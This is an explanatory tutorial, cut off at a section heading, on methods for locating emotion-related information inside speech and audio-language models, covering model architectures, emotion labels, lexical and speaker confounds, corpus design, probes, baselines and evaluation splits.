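# Methods for locating emotion-related information in speech model representations

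## What it means to locate emotion inside a speech model

Speech models are neural networks that take recorded speech as input, produce speech as output, or do both. Transcription software, voice assistants and programs that read text aloud use them. Given a recording, a speech model turns it into numbers and passes them through layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the previous one. Some of these numbers vary with whether the speaker sounds angry, pleased, sad or tired. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, try to find out which numbers vary this way, in which layers, and whether they affect the model's output.

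Someone who dreaded a meeting might say "They moved the meeting to Friday" fast, in a high and lively voice, while someone who had plans for Friday might say it slowly and let it trail off. Because the words are the same, a listener can tell which speaker is pleased only from acoustic cues, which are the pitch, loudness, tempo and voice quality of the delivery. If the speaker had said "Wonderful, they moved the meeting", the word "wonderful" would have been a lexical cue, revealing the emotion even in a transcript. Everyday speech mixes the two kinds of cue, which is a large part of why findings about emotion in a speech model are hard to interpret.

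### One recording in four kinds of model

Suppose the Friday sentence lasts three seconds. At 16,000 measurements a second, it is a list of 48,000 numbers. A speech encoder is the network that turns this list into a sequence of activation vectors. The encoder in *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) has two parts. First, seven blocks of filters slide along the waveform and condense it to one vector for about every 20 milliseconds, or roughly 150 for the Friday sentence. A Transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, then passes the sequence through 12 layers in the smaller version and 24 in the larger. Each layer outputs a sequence of the same length, with 768 numbers per vector in the smaller version and 1,024 in the larger, and each vector can draw on the whole recording.

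An activation is the vector that a layer computes for one such stretch of audio, or a single entry of that vector. The smaller model computes about 1.4 million entries for the Friday sentence (150 stretches, 12 layers, 768 entries). Researchers often reduce this to one vector per layer by averaging each layer's vectors over time (mean pooling).

Writers use "neuron" more loosely. Some mean one entry of a layer's output, while others mean one entry of a wider vector inside the layer. The wider vector comes from the feed-forward step in every Transformer layer, which expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 and then reduces them to 768 again.

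The speech model wav2vec 2.0 learns without transcripts or emotion labels. About half of the time steps are hidden during training, and the network learns to pick out the true content of each hidden step from among 100 decoys taken from elsewhere in the same recording. Encoders that learn from unlabelled audio in this way are called self-supervised. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) keeps much the same architecture but changes the training task. A clustering algorithm sorts short frames of speech into 100 groups by their acoustic features, and the network predicts the group of each hidden frame. A second round repeats this with 500 groups formed from the network's own activations. *WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extends this method by mixing noise or a second speaker into the input while keeping the groups of the original speech as the target, and trains on 94,000 hours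 of audio.

None of these training tasks refers to emotion. But Hsu and colleagues listed emotion among the things a faithful representation of speech should include, and WavLM is trained to distinguish a main speaker from an interfering one, which takes information about the voice. Only measurement can show whether that information extends to emotion.

The choice of layer matters as well. In *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) compared the layers of wav2vec 2.0 with outside reference features. The shallowest layers resemble acoustic features. Deeper layers reflect phonetic information, then word identity, then word meaning, and the last layers become more like the input again. The study did not examine emotion, but results like these make it sensible to ask which layer holds emotion-related information.

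*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Its input is a spectrogram, a chart of the energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, cut into 30-second segments. The encoder halves the time resolution, so each vector again stands for 20 milliseconds. In the largest version, the encoder has 32 layers of width 1,280. A decoder with the same number of layers writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The two readings of the Friday sentence have the same transcript, except perhaps for an exclamation mark, so training on transcripts gives the model little direct reward for telling them apart.

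An audio-language model takes speech as input and answers in text. Such models typically take their encoder from Whisper, as *Whisper-AuT* (2026) notes. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that joins a Whisper encoder to the language model Qwen-7B. An added pooling step makes each vector cover about 40 milliseconds, so the Friday sentence leaves the encoder as some 75 vectors. Each vector has 1,280 entries, but the language model works with vectors of 4,096, so a projector must convert one size to the other. In Qwen2-Audio the projector is a single linear map, according to *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Other designs use more complex projectors. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes a two-layer network whose outputs replace placeholder positions in the language model's input, and Granite-Speech, one of the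 models in *SALSA* (2026), uses a small Transformer-like module.

After the projector, the 75 vectors enter the decoder alongside the tokens of a typed question such as "How does the speaker sound?" Every decoder layer computes an activation for each audio and text position, and the model's answer comes from the last of these activations. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, look for neurons in this decoder. For each neuron at each token position, they record one number from the gate that scales the other values in the feed-forward step up or down.

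A model that generates speech needs further parts. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes two linked networks, the Thinker and the Talker. The Thinker is an audio-language model of the kind just described. The Talker takes the Thinker's activations and the words it outputs, and produces speech tokens, which are codes for short pieces of sound. Further networks turn these codes into a spectrogram and then a waveform. The Qwen team passes on activations as well as words because the voice starts before the sentence is complete and must already have a tone, which the activations convey implicitly. Such a model can therefore represent both the emotion in the user's voice and the emotion to be expressed in its own, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

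Text-to-speech models read out a given text, so the only emotional speech to study is their output. *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026) explains why this is difficult. An audio-language model's answer "angry" is a token at a known position, but anger in a text-to-speech model's output is spread over many speech tokens and cannot be heard until a separate stage turns them into sound. Researchers therefore have to choose where to read the activations. *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) reads the language-model stage at the last token of a complete utterance, but in the stage that shapes the sound it uses only the frames that a classifier marks as relevant to emotion. For Moshi, a model that can listen and speak at the same time, *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) forces the model to output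 real emotional recordings and reads the last few frames.

### What an emotion label records

To look for emotion in these activations, a researcher needs a label for each recording. Most recent work on audio-language and text-to-speech models uses categories as labels. Zhao and colleagues use three datasets that all include anger, happiness, sadness and neutral; two also include surprise, and the third includes frustration. So a result about "emotion" usually refers to a few categories like these, including neutral, which stands for the absence of emotion.

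The main alternative to category labels is to rate each recording on continuous scales of valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. Anger and joy are both high in arousal but far apart in valence, while sadness tends to be low in both. Category labels can hide which of these dimensions a classifier relies on. A classifier that separates angry from sad recordings might be detecting arousal through loudness and tempo. It could then fail to separate anger from joy, so calling it an anger detector would be an overstatement.

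Emotion labels also differ in whether the speech they describe is acted or spontaneous. In acted speech, a performer reads a prescribed sentence in a prescribed emotion, which lets researchers hold the words fixed, but the performance may be exaggerated. Spontaneous speech from conversations or broadcasts is closer to what a deployed model receives, but angry people also tend to say angry things, so the acoustic and lexical cues tend to occur together.

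Finally, a label can record the emotion the speaker meant to convey or the one listeners perceived, and a mismatch between the two introduces errors into any work that relies on the labels. Neither kind of label records what the speaker felt. Zhao and colleagues state that their results do not validate emotion inference as a reliable proxy for a person's mental state, and the same caution seems right for the whole field.

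### Three claims behind "emotion is in layer 20"

A statement such as "emotion is in layer 20" is ambiguous even about location, because a model's encoder and decoder number their layers separately. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Koduru and colleagues could read speaking style most accurately around layer 22 of the encoder. Zhao and colleagues studied the same model and two others, and found emotion-sensitive neurons clustering in several bands of the decoder, one of them at layers 19 to 22. Despite their similar numbers, the two locations are about thirty layers and a projector apart.

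Even when the place is clear, saying that emotion is located there can mean three different things. The weakest is that the emotion label is decodable there, meaning that a stated kind of classifier, trained on the layer's activations, can predict the label for recordings it did not see in training. This is easy to satisfy, sometimes so easy that it hardly distinguishes one layer from another. For example, *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports classifiers that tell emotional from neutral speech with a score of 0.966 at the shallowest layer tested and 1.000 at most of the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

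Decoding emotion from a layer also doesn't establish whether the classifier relies on the voice or the words. *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (2026) trained separate classifiers for the emotion in the voice and the sentiment of the words, at successive layers of three models. In the base versions, accuracy for the voice fell with depth while accuracy for the words rose. A single "emotion" classifier trained on recordings where voice and words agree could therefore have steady accuracy across layers even as the information it relies on shifts from the voice to the words.

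A different claim is that the layer arranges recordings by emotion, so that recordings with the same emotion have activations that are closer together. Two angry recordings of different sentences would then be closer than an angry and a sad recording of the same sentence. A classifier can decode emotion even if other differences between recordings affect these distances more, since it may need only a few directions in the 1,280-dimensional activation space, including ones along which activations vary little.

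Speaking style can be detectable in a speech model's representations even when it barely changes how sentences are arranged relative to one another. Koduru and colleagues tested the model Whisper on recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, including happy, sad and whispered. The sentences kept nearly the same arrangement across styles, with similarity scores between 0.92 and 1.00 in every encoder layer. Yet a classifier identified the style about 83% of the time in the late layers, compared with 14% by chance. Both results are possible if, for example, whispering shifts every sentence's representation by the same amount in the same direction, which leaves the arrangement unchanged but gives the classifier a shift to detect.

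The strongest claim is that the model uses the emotion information it contains, so that removing or changing that information alters the output in the way predicted. Only an experiment that interferes with the model can establish this. Zhao and colleagues switched off 0.5% of the decoder neurons they monitored, chosen for their link to one emotion. With the two better selection methods, the model's accuracy on that emotion fell by about 12 to 15 percentage points, while its accuracy on other emotions changed by less than two points on average. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons changed accuracy by about half a point at most. These results are good evidence that the models tested use the information on these datasets.

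Even if a classifier can accurately decode information from a model's representations, the model may not use that information. Koduru and colleagues could decode speaking style with 78 to 80% accuracy throughout Qwen2-Audio's decoder, but when they asked the model to describe the tone, its answer matched the style in only 19.7% of cases. This suggests that the model doesn't use the style information but doesn't prove it, because they ran no causal test on the decoder, and part of the gap may come from the model describing the same tone in different words.

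### The methods, and the models they can reach

Six methods supply most of the evidence, and they test different claims. A probe is a small classifier trained on frozen activations to predict a label such as emotion. It tests whether the label can be decoded from those activations.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores, from 0 to 1, how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same items, such as the same recordings in two layers. The score is always relative to whatever the researcher chose for the comparison.

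A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. If one feature responds mainly to angry speech, that is evidence that the label "angry" can be decoded in a compact form, and it gives researchers a specific feature to alter.

The remaining methods test whether the model uses emotion-related information. Ablation tests whether the model needs chosen neurons, features or directions by switching them off and recording what the model can no longer do.

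Activation patching replaces a model's activations from one recording with those from another. For example, a researcher might replace activations from a weary reading of a sentence with those from a cheerful reading of the same sentence. If the model's output shifts toward its output for the cheerful reading, the patched activations carried the difference between the two.

Steering adds to or amplifies chosen activations to shift the output towards a target emotion. It often uses an emotion direction, which is the mean activation for that emotion minus the mean for neutral speech. If steering works, it shows that the intervention is enough to change the output, but not that the model relies on that direction without steering.

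All of this requires access to activations. Someone who can only send audio to a company's service can measure only the replies. The published evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, whose developers let others download the trained parameters. These include wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper. Among audio-language models, current work concentrates on Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3; *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) lists public checkpoints for the first three. For generated speech, researchers have used Moshi and IndexTTS2, the text-to-speech model in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026).

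Studies are covering a wider range of models and languages. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) covers four models and 12 languages, and reports that the emotion-sensitive neurons found separately in each language hardly overlap. Results from English alone may therefore not hold for other languages.

Newer architectures also differ from the ones researchers have examined most closely. According to *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025), Qwen3-Omni replaces the Whisper encoder with one trained from scratch that outputs 12.5 vectors a second. At that rate, the Friday sentence shrinks to about 38 vectors. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) states that the model's Talker no longer receives the Thinker's text representations and conditions on audio and visual features instead. Qwen3-Omni may therefore lack a route by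 which emotion reaches the voice in Qwen2.5-Omni.

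## Choosing recordings and extracting activations

If all the angry recordings in a dataset contain one sentence and all the sad recordings contain another, a classifier trained on a speech model's activations could predict the emotion from the sentence alone. It would succeed at any layer that carries information about words, so its accuracy would not show whether the model represents an angry voice. A sparse autoencoder feature or an emotion direction computed from these recordings would also mix the sentence with the emotion.

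Anything that varies with the emotion label in this way is a confound. The spoken words are the most troublesome confound, and a small example shows how much they can contribute.

### A shortcut in 72 recordings

Four speakers each record three sentences six times. They mostly choose an emotion that suits the words, as people do in conversation. Each speaker contributes a quarter of the recordings in every cell of the table.

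| Sentence | Angry | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You broke it again" | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| "We won the match" | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| "The dog died last night" | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Each of the three emotions has 24 recordings, so guessing scores 33%. A classifier that uses only the sentence and predicts its most common emotion is right for 48 of the 72 recordings, or 67%. Testing on a new speaker doesn't expose this shortcut, because a classifier trained on the other three speakers learns the same three associations between sentence and emotion and also scores 67% on the fourth. A probe that scored 70% on these recordings would beat the sentence-only classifier by only about three percentage points.

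Testing on a new sentence causes a different problem, because the proportions of emotions can differ between the training and test data. With the sentence about the dog held out, the training data contain 20 angry, 20 happy and 8 sad recordings, while 16 of the 24 test recordings are sad. A classifier with no useful information would tend to answer "angry" or "happy" and score 17%, so a low score might reflect only this difference.

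A crossed design, in which every speaker reads every sentence in every emotion, fixes this problem. If each speaker reads each sentence twice in each emotion, each of the nine cells in the table holds eight recordings. The sentence-only classifier is then right a third of the time, whichever emotion it picks for a sentence.

The crossed design also allows a stricter test. A researcher can train the probe on two sentences from three speakers (36 recordings) and test it on the third sentence from the fourth speaker (6 recordings). Repeating this for all twelve combinations of held-out sentence and speaker tests every recording once. If the probe still scores 70%, it has learned something that carries over to both new words and new voices, although this could be an artifact of how the recordings were made.

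### Speaker, session and sound level

Speaker identity predicts emotion whenever some speakers contribute more of one emotion than others do. Even with balanced speakers, a classifier trained and tested on the same people can learn how each of them sounds when angry, which may not help with anyone else. *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems* (Antoniou, Katsamanis et al., 2023) collects published results on IEMOCAP, a widely used set of acted dialogues. One system built on HuBERT reached 79.6% accuracy when training and test recordings shared speakers and 73.0% when they did not. Another fell from 81.0% to 74.2%. These gaps of six to seven points are as large as many of the improvements papers report, though the evaluations also differed in other details.

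If women supply most of the happy recordings, a classifier can do well by detecting high-pitched voices, because women's voices are higher on average and pitch also rises with excitement. In *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2022), Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues plotted the activations of a conventional convolutional network for two corpora. The recordings formed two main clusters, one for each corpus, with smaller groups for sex and individual speakers. These groupings were more pronounced than grouping by valence. Similar plots for wav2vec 2.0 showed no such clusters, but Wagner and colleagues caution that a two-dimensional plot is not conclusive, since accuracy still varied strongly from speaker to speaker.

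Each recording session has its own microphone, room and background noise, and often its own topic. A podcast episode about bereavement may contain most of one speaker's sad recordings, all with the same background noise. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (2026) therefore assigns each podcast episode entirely to one half of the data, so that the two halves never share a session.

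Loudness is harder to classify because it depends on both the speaker's emotion and the recording setup. Angry people raise their voices, but a speaker who sits nearer the microphone also sounds louder in the recording. Some models remove part of this difference. For example, wav2vec 2.0 takes a waveform rescaled to zero mean and unit variance, which cancels differences in overall level. However, silence counts towards the variance, so if half of a file is silent, its speech ends up with about 1.4 times the amplitude of the same speech in a file without silence.

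Duration can also reflect both emotion and editing, since people often speak slowly when sad, but the length of a file depends on where someone cut it. Length can still affect activations after they are averaged over time. Whisper pads every recording to 30 seconds, so its encoder returns 1,500 vectors for the three-second Friday sentence, and only about 150 of them cover speech. Padding makes up nine-tenths of an average over all 1,500, and that proportion changes with the length of the recording. Researchers should therefore average only over the positions that contain the recording.

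Pauses can remain a confound even in a crossed design. In EMO-DB, a German corpus, all the actors speak the same ten sentences. *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports a manual check in which all the speakers put longer pauses into sad readings and spoke angry ones in a staccato rhythm. A classifier could learn these rhythms for each of the ten sentences without learning anything that applies to new sentences. Trimming silence at the start and end of each file removes the accidental pauses. Researchers who want to know whether the model represents sad delivery should keep the pauses inside a sentence, while those studying voice quality alone should equalise them.

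### What the main corpora hold fixed

Much of the evidence comes from seven corpora. In four, performers read fixed sentences in several emotions or styles. The other three contain dialogue or spontaneous speech, where words and emotion vary together.

| Corpus | Speakers | Material | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 91 actors | 12 sentences, each in six emotions including neutral | Instruction to the actor; listeners' ratings also available |
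| RAVDESS | 24 actors | 2 sentences in eight emotions including neutral and calm | Instruction to the actor |
| ESD | 10 English, 10 Mandarin | 350 sentences per language, each in five emotions including neutral | Instruction to the speaker |
| Expresso | 4 | Sentences read in several styles, plus improvised dialogue | Instructed style |
| IEMOCAP | 10, in five pairs | Scripted and improvised dialogue | Three annotators per segment |
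| MELD | Cast of a television comedy | Scripted dialogue from *Friends* | Majority vote of annotators |
| MSP-Podcast | Hundreds | Spontaneous speech from podcasts | Crowdsourced annotators |

CREMA-D, RAVDESS and ESD come closest to the crossed design. RAVDESS has only two sentences, so the only sentence-disjoint test is to train on one and test on the other. ESD has plenty of sentences but only ten voices per language. CREMA-D is the most balanced of the three, though its actors perform emotions on request. Expresso, the source of the same-sentence recordings in Koduru and colleagues' study of four audio models, allows close comparisons between styles, but it has only four speakers and so provides little evidence of how far a result extends to other people.

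In IEMOCAP, each pair of actors has its own session, so session and speaker effects are confounded. The scripts also recur across sessions. MELD's standard split has the same lead actors in its training and test partitions, so it does not test generalization to new speakers. MSP-Podcast has many speakers and natural emotion, but its design does not prevent the words from predicting the emotion label.

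Datasets also differ in how many people annotated them. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) counts 12,913 annotators in the training set of one MSP-Podcast release and only six in all of IEMOCAP. Researchers also tend to drop the difficult cases. The usual four-emotion version of IEMOCAP keeps 5,531 of roughly 10,000 segments. In *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features*, Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2024) discarded segments on which the annotators disagreed, and they note that this common practice is not ideal. Results from the filtered data describe speech whose emotion was fairly clear to listeners, and accuracy on ordinary conversation is likely to be lower.

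### Evidence for the lexical shortcut

For years, speech models predicted arousal well but valence badly, a difference Wagner and colleagues call the valence gap. They measured performance with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when predictions match listeners' ratings perfectly and 0 when the two are unrelated. An earlier audio-only system had reached 0.377 for valence on MSP-Podcast. They raised this to about 0.64 by fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which means training the models' Transformer layers further on emotion ratings.

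Much of the improvement came from the words. Wagner and colleagues had a text-to-speech program read transcripts of the test recordings in a neutral voice, which removed the speakers' acoustic cues but kept what they said. Their best model overall still scored 0.426 for valence on this synthetic speech, compared with 0.635 on the original recordings. *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge* (Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up using openly available tools, reported 0.386 for valence, even though about a third of the words in its automatic transcripts were wrong. The score for arousal was only 0.041.

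When its Transformer layers were frozen and only an output layer was trained on the ratings, the same model had a valence score of 0.40 on the original recordings but only 0.02 on the synthetic ones, so it was making almost no use of the words. This matters for probing, which normally uses frozen activations. But the output layer received only the time-averaged activations of the last layer, and in wav2vec 2.0 information about words is stronger in earlier layers. A probe on a middle layer could well pick up information about words that this output layer did not use.

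Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also checked which properties of words the fine-tuned model responded to. They synthesised sentences about air travel in a neutral voice and changed single words. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicted valence averaged 0.395 for sentences with a negative word such as "dreadful", 0.565 with a neutral word and 0.692 with a positive one, although only the difference between negative and neutral was statistically significant. Negation tended to lower predicted valence even for negative phrases, where it should have raised it. In the training data, recordings with more negations had slightly lower valence ratings, and the model had probably learned that association instead of what negation means.

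Newer work finds the shortcut in other corpora. In *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition*, Combei (2025) transcribed MELD with Whisper and trained a classifier on a text model's activations for the transcripts. It scored 51.5% on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 49.3% for his best classifier on speech activations. With human transcripts, the text score rose to 60.9%. Automatic transcripts can therefore understate how informative the words are, which is a reason to use human transcripts for this check when available.

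Keeping the speakers apart does not remove the shortcut. In the SAVEE corpus, for example, four men read the same 120 sentences, and two-thirds of the sentences occur in only one emotion. Chen and Rudnicky (2021), in *Exploring Wav2vec 2.0 Fine Tuning for Improved Speech Emotion Recognition*, tested each speaker with a model trained on the other three. Their better methods averaged about 71% accuracy, while human listeners had averaged 66.5%. They suspect that the model used the link between sentence and emotion, while the listeners judged the voice alone. They did not test this directly, but the result is what we would expect from the 72-recording example.

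A model's training data also affect how much its activations reflect words and voice. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) reports that after an audio model was trained further on spoken words paired with transcripts, its accuracy at spotting keywords rose by 76 percentage points, but its accuracy on emotion in RAVDESS fell from 35% to 21%. A short period of further training on CREMA-D, where the words cannot reveal the emotion, raised emotion accuracy to between 51% and 54% and lowered keyword accuracy by five or six points. Because so little training reversed the loss, a lack of capacity seems unlikely to explain it. The transcript training probably did not reward keeping information about the voice.

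Research on text models suggests that choosing sentences without emotion words isn't enough to avoid the shortcut. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, notes that earlier studies of emotion in language models used texts full of words like "devastated", so a probe might have detected the words rather than the situation. He wrote 96 short scenes, each conveying one of eight emotions only through events and behaviour, such as a table laid for two beside an urn. He then trained probes on the activations of six language models.

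Probes that only had to tell emotional scenes from neutral ones were almost perfect in all six models. To rule out that they were detecting vivid writing, Keeman gave one probe 24 neutral scenes with just as much sensory detail, and it classified none of them as emotional. Naming the emotion was a little harder. Probes scored 1% to 7% lower on the scenes without keywords than on the keyword-rich texts, with the largest drops in the smallest models. The missing keywords may not explain the whole drop, since the two sets of texts came from different writers.

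A text can thus still be recognized as emotional after its emotion words are removed, but identifying the emotion depends partly on those words. For speech research, this means that a sentence can carry a strong lexical cue even if it contains no emotion words. Only a crossed design ensures that the words cannot predict the label. Researchers can also use items whose words and voice express different emotions, such as those included in the benchmark from *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025).

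Filtering the audio is a less reliable solution. A low-pass filter muffles speech by removing high frequencies, so a listener hears the melody but struggles to follow the words. However, *Prosody-to-Text* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned Whisper model could recover some of the wording from such recordings.

### Reading the activations

Once the recordings are ready, the researcher runs the model on them and saves its activations. Saving every layer is usually practical, since mean pooling leaves only 9,216 numbers per recording across all layers of the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model. Reading only the last layer can be misleading. In a 48-layer relative of wav2vec 2.0, Combei got his best score at layer 26, 48.9% compared with 42.4% at the last layer. He chose the layer on one set of recordings and reported the final result on another. Choosing the best of so many layers on the test recordings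 would have biased the score upward, because a layer can do well on a particular set of recordings by chance.

Researchers can also read activations at several points within each layer. Keeman saved the output of the attention step, the output of the feed-forward step and the running total to which both are added. Emotion-related information can peak at different depths in these three, so a layer number is hard to interpret unless the paper also specifies which one it refers to.

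In an audio-language model, the researcher must also choose token positions. An activation in the decoder can depend only on its own token and those before it, so if the recording precedes the question, activations at the audio positions reflect the audio but not the question. The last position before the answer reflects both, and may already contain the model's answer. A probe there could be detecting the model's choice of the word "angry" rather than its representation of the voice. The prompt can also leak information, for instance by listing the possible emotions or giving examples. Keeman took activations from his text models at the colon after the word "Answer", following two worked examples. When he repeated the test on one model without the examples, the probes did just as well, so the examples were not the source of the signal.

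Mean pooling makes recordings of different lengths easy to compare, and Chen and Rudnicky chose it after trying several alternatives. But it discards order and dilutes short events. A sob lasting a fifth of a second covers about 10 of the Friday sentence's 150 vectors. Frame-level activations keep such events, but each frame gets the label of the whole recording, even if nothing emotional happens in that frame. Frames from one recording are also very similar to each other, so they must all go into the same set, either training or test.

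Averaging over single words is a compromise. Cassini, Hain and Ragni (2025) used it to study emphasis in *Emphasis Sensitivity in Speech Representations*. They located word boundaries automatically, averaged the frames within each word, and paired emphasised and neutral versions of the same word in the same sentence and synthetic voice. They then subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. The differences predicted how much longer the emphasised word was, but they were much worse than the original vectors at predicting which word it was. The same subtraction is possible for emotion in any corpus where a speaker reads the same sentence in two emotions, and it removes much of the information about words and voice before a probe is trained.

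Activations usually need rescaling before analysis, because a few entries with large values can dominate distances and slow the training of a probe. The researcher should compute each entry's mean and spread from the training recordings alone, because including the test recordings would leak information about them into training. Subtracting each speaker's own mean removes much of what is constant in their voice, but it assumes that all speakers contribute a similar mixture of emotions. If a speaker appears only in angry recordings, the subtraction also removes the anger.

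### Splits and baselines

Pepino and colleagues measured how much the split between training and test data affects classifier results on IEMOCAP. They compared random splits, splits that kept speakers apart, and splits that kept both speakers and scripts apart. Random splits inflated the audio classifier's results. Even speaker-disjoint splits inflated the text classifier's results, because actors in different sessions performed the same scripts. The five standard partitions in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) use three sessions for training, one for development and one for testing. They keep speakers apart but not scripts. Since a speech model's activations carry information about words, a probe can benefit from the repeated scripts too.

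An average over a few speakers can also hide large differences. With Chen and Rudnicky's simplest method, mean accuracy on the four SAVEE speakers was 62%, but the individual accuracies were 75%, 79%, 56% and 39%. If one layer beats its neighbour by two points in such a corpus, it may do so because of one speaker, so results should include the spread across speakers.

Before interpreting a probe's score, researchers should compare it with baselines trained on simpler inputs, using the same split. The text-only baseline is a classifier trained on transcripts. With no speakers or scripts shared between training and test data, Pepino and colleagues got 55% from text on IEMOCAP's four emotions, where chance is 25%. They got 51% on MSP-Podcast, which has no repeated scripts. A probe score of 55% on either corpus is therefore not evidence that a speech model represents anything about the voice.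 In a fully crossed corpus, the text-only baseline should be at chance, and a higher score indicates a mistake in the split or the labels.

A second baseline uses simple acoustic features. Pepino and colleagues measured pitch, loudness, small irregularities in the voice and the coarse shape of the spectrum, and trained a small network on them. It scored 56% on IEMOCAP and 46% on MSP-Podcast. Adding text raised the scores to about 65% and 59%, so voice and words each contributed something the other did not. A probe on a speech model's activations needs to beat the acoustic baseline to show that they encode more than pitch and loudness.

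The untrained network is a copy of the speech model with random weights, which the researcher leaves frozen and probes in the same way as the original. Random layers still pass on differences in the sound, and a probe may find some entries that track emotion among the hundreds in each vector. Only the original model's margin over this copy is due to its training. Wagner and colleagues ran a related experiment, but they trained the randomly initialised network on emotion ratings instead of freezing it. It reached 0.624 for arousal and 0.123 for valence, compared with 0.745 and 0.635 for the pretrained model. Predicting arousal evidently needs little pretraining, and a frozen untrained copy may well do better on arousal than on valence too.

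Another useful baseline is a classifier trained only on the length of each recording and the proportion of it that is silent. *Two-stage dimensional emotion recognition by fusing predictions of acoustic and text networks* (2022) included the proportion of silence among the acoustic inputs in its best combination of audio and text, so silence can carry information about emotion. If this classifier is nearly as accurate as the probe, the probe may have found little more than tempo and pauses, or the way someone trimmed the files.

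## Training probes to read emotion from each layer

Researchers usually train one probe on each layer of a frozen speech model and plot accuracy against depth. The resulting curve, called a layer profile, shows at which layer a simple classifier best predicts the emotion label.

### From activations to a score

Suppose a researcher runs the crossed version of the 72-recording example (four speakers, three emotions) through the encoder of the largest Whisper model. For each of the encoder's 32 layers, the researcher averages the activations over the positions that contain speech. This produces one table per layer, with 1,280 columns and a row for each of the 72 recordings.

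The researcher sets aside one speaker's 18 recordings for testing. The other 54 supply the mean and standard deviation of every column, which the researcher uses to rescale all 72 rows. The usual probe is logistic regression. For a rescaled row x, the probability it gives to emotion k is

p(k | x) = exp(wₖ·x + bₖ) / Σₘ exp(wₘ·x + bₘ)

Here wₖ is a list of 1,280 weights for emotion k, and wₖ·x multiplies each entry of x by its weight and adds up the results. The constant bₖ raises or lowers the score for that emotion across all recordings. Dividing by the sum over all emotions makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training looks for the weights and constants that minimise

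−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + (λ/2) Σₖ ‖wₖ‖²

The first term is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct label yᵢ of each training recording. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (some software uses C = 1/λ instead). To choose λ, the researcher trains on two of the three training speakers, tests on the third, and keeps the value that works best on average. The researcher then retrains the probe on all three and tests it on the speaker set aside at the start. The researcher repeats this procedure at every layer, holding out each speaker in turn.

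The penalty matters because the probe has 3,843 parameters and only 54 recordings to learn them from. With more features than recordings, a linear classifier can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones, so accuracy on the training recordings doesn't show whether a layer encodes emotion. Accuracy on held-out speakers is still a fair measure, but it may be low because many different weightings fit the training data and most of them rely on chance patterns in it.

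Another remedy is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the columns with a few combinations along which the training recordings vary most. In *Is Text All You Need?*, Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that 32 such combinations (67.8% accuracy) predicted emotion as well as all 3,584 entries of their vectors (66.8%). However, PCA can discard emotion-related directions if activations vary little along them.

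The score to report is balanced accuracy, the share of each emotion's recordings that the probe classifies correctly, averaged over the emotions. If a dataset has eight emotions and 84% of its recordings are neutral, a probe that always predicts "neutral" has an accuracy of 84% but a balanced accuracy of 12.5%.

A score also needs a measure of spread, but papers use the ± sign for very different kinds of variation. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a best balanced accuracy of 82.5% ± 0.9 points over five runs. The runs used the same test speakers and differed only in the probe's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Hsu and colleagues randomly divided 132 speakers into folds ten times, and the accuracy of one of their probes varied by ± 5.7 points. The assignment of speakers to folds can evidently affect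 accuracy far more than the randomness of training.

Researchers should compare layers on the same folds. In the study by Hsu and colleagues, one set of vectors scored higher than another in all ten folds, by 3.5 to 8.2 points, although their overall scores (63.3% ± 5.2 and 57.6% ± 5.7) look inconclusive. This consistency is informative, even though the folds reuse the same speakers and so are not ten independent experiments.

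The choice of label can change the result as much as the choice of layer. Giordano and colleagues used an Italian corpus that labels each recording with the emotion the speaker was asked to express and with the judgements of five listeners. Their best probe for the requested emotion scored 82.5%, while their best probe for the listeners' most common answer scored 74.6% and used a different layer. The probe trained on listeners' answers was right 92% of the time on recordings where all five listeners agreed, but only 48% of the time where their vote was tied.

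### Linear probes, nonlinear probes and mixtures of layers

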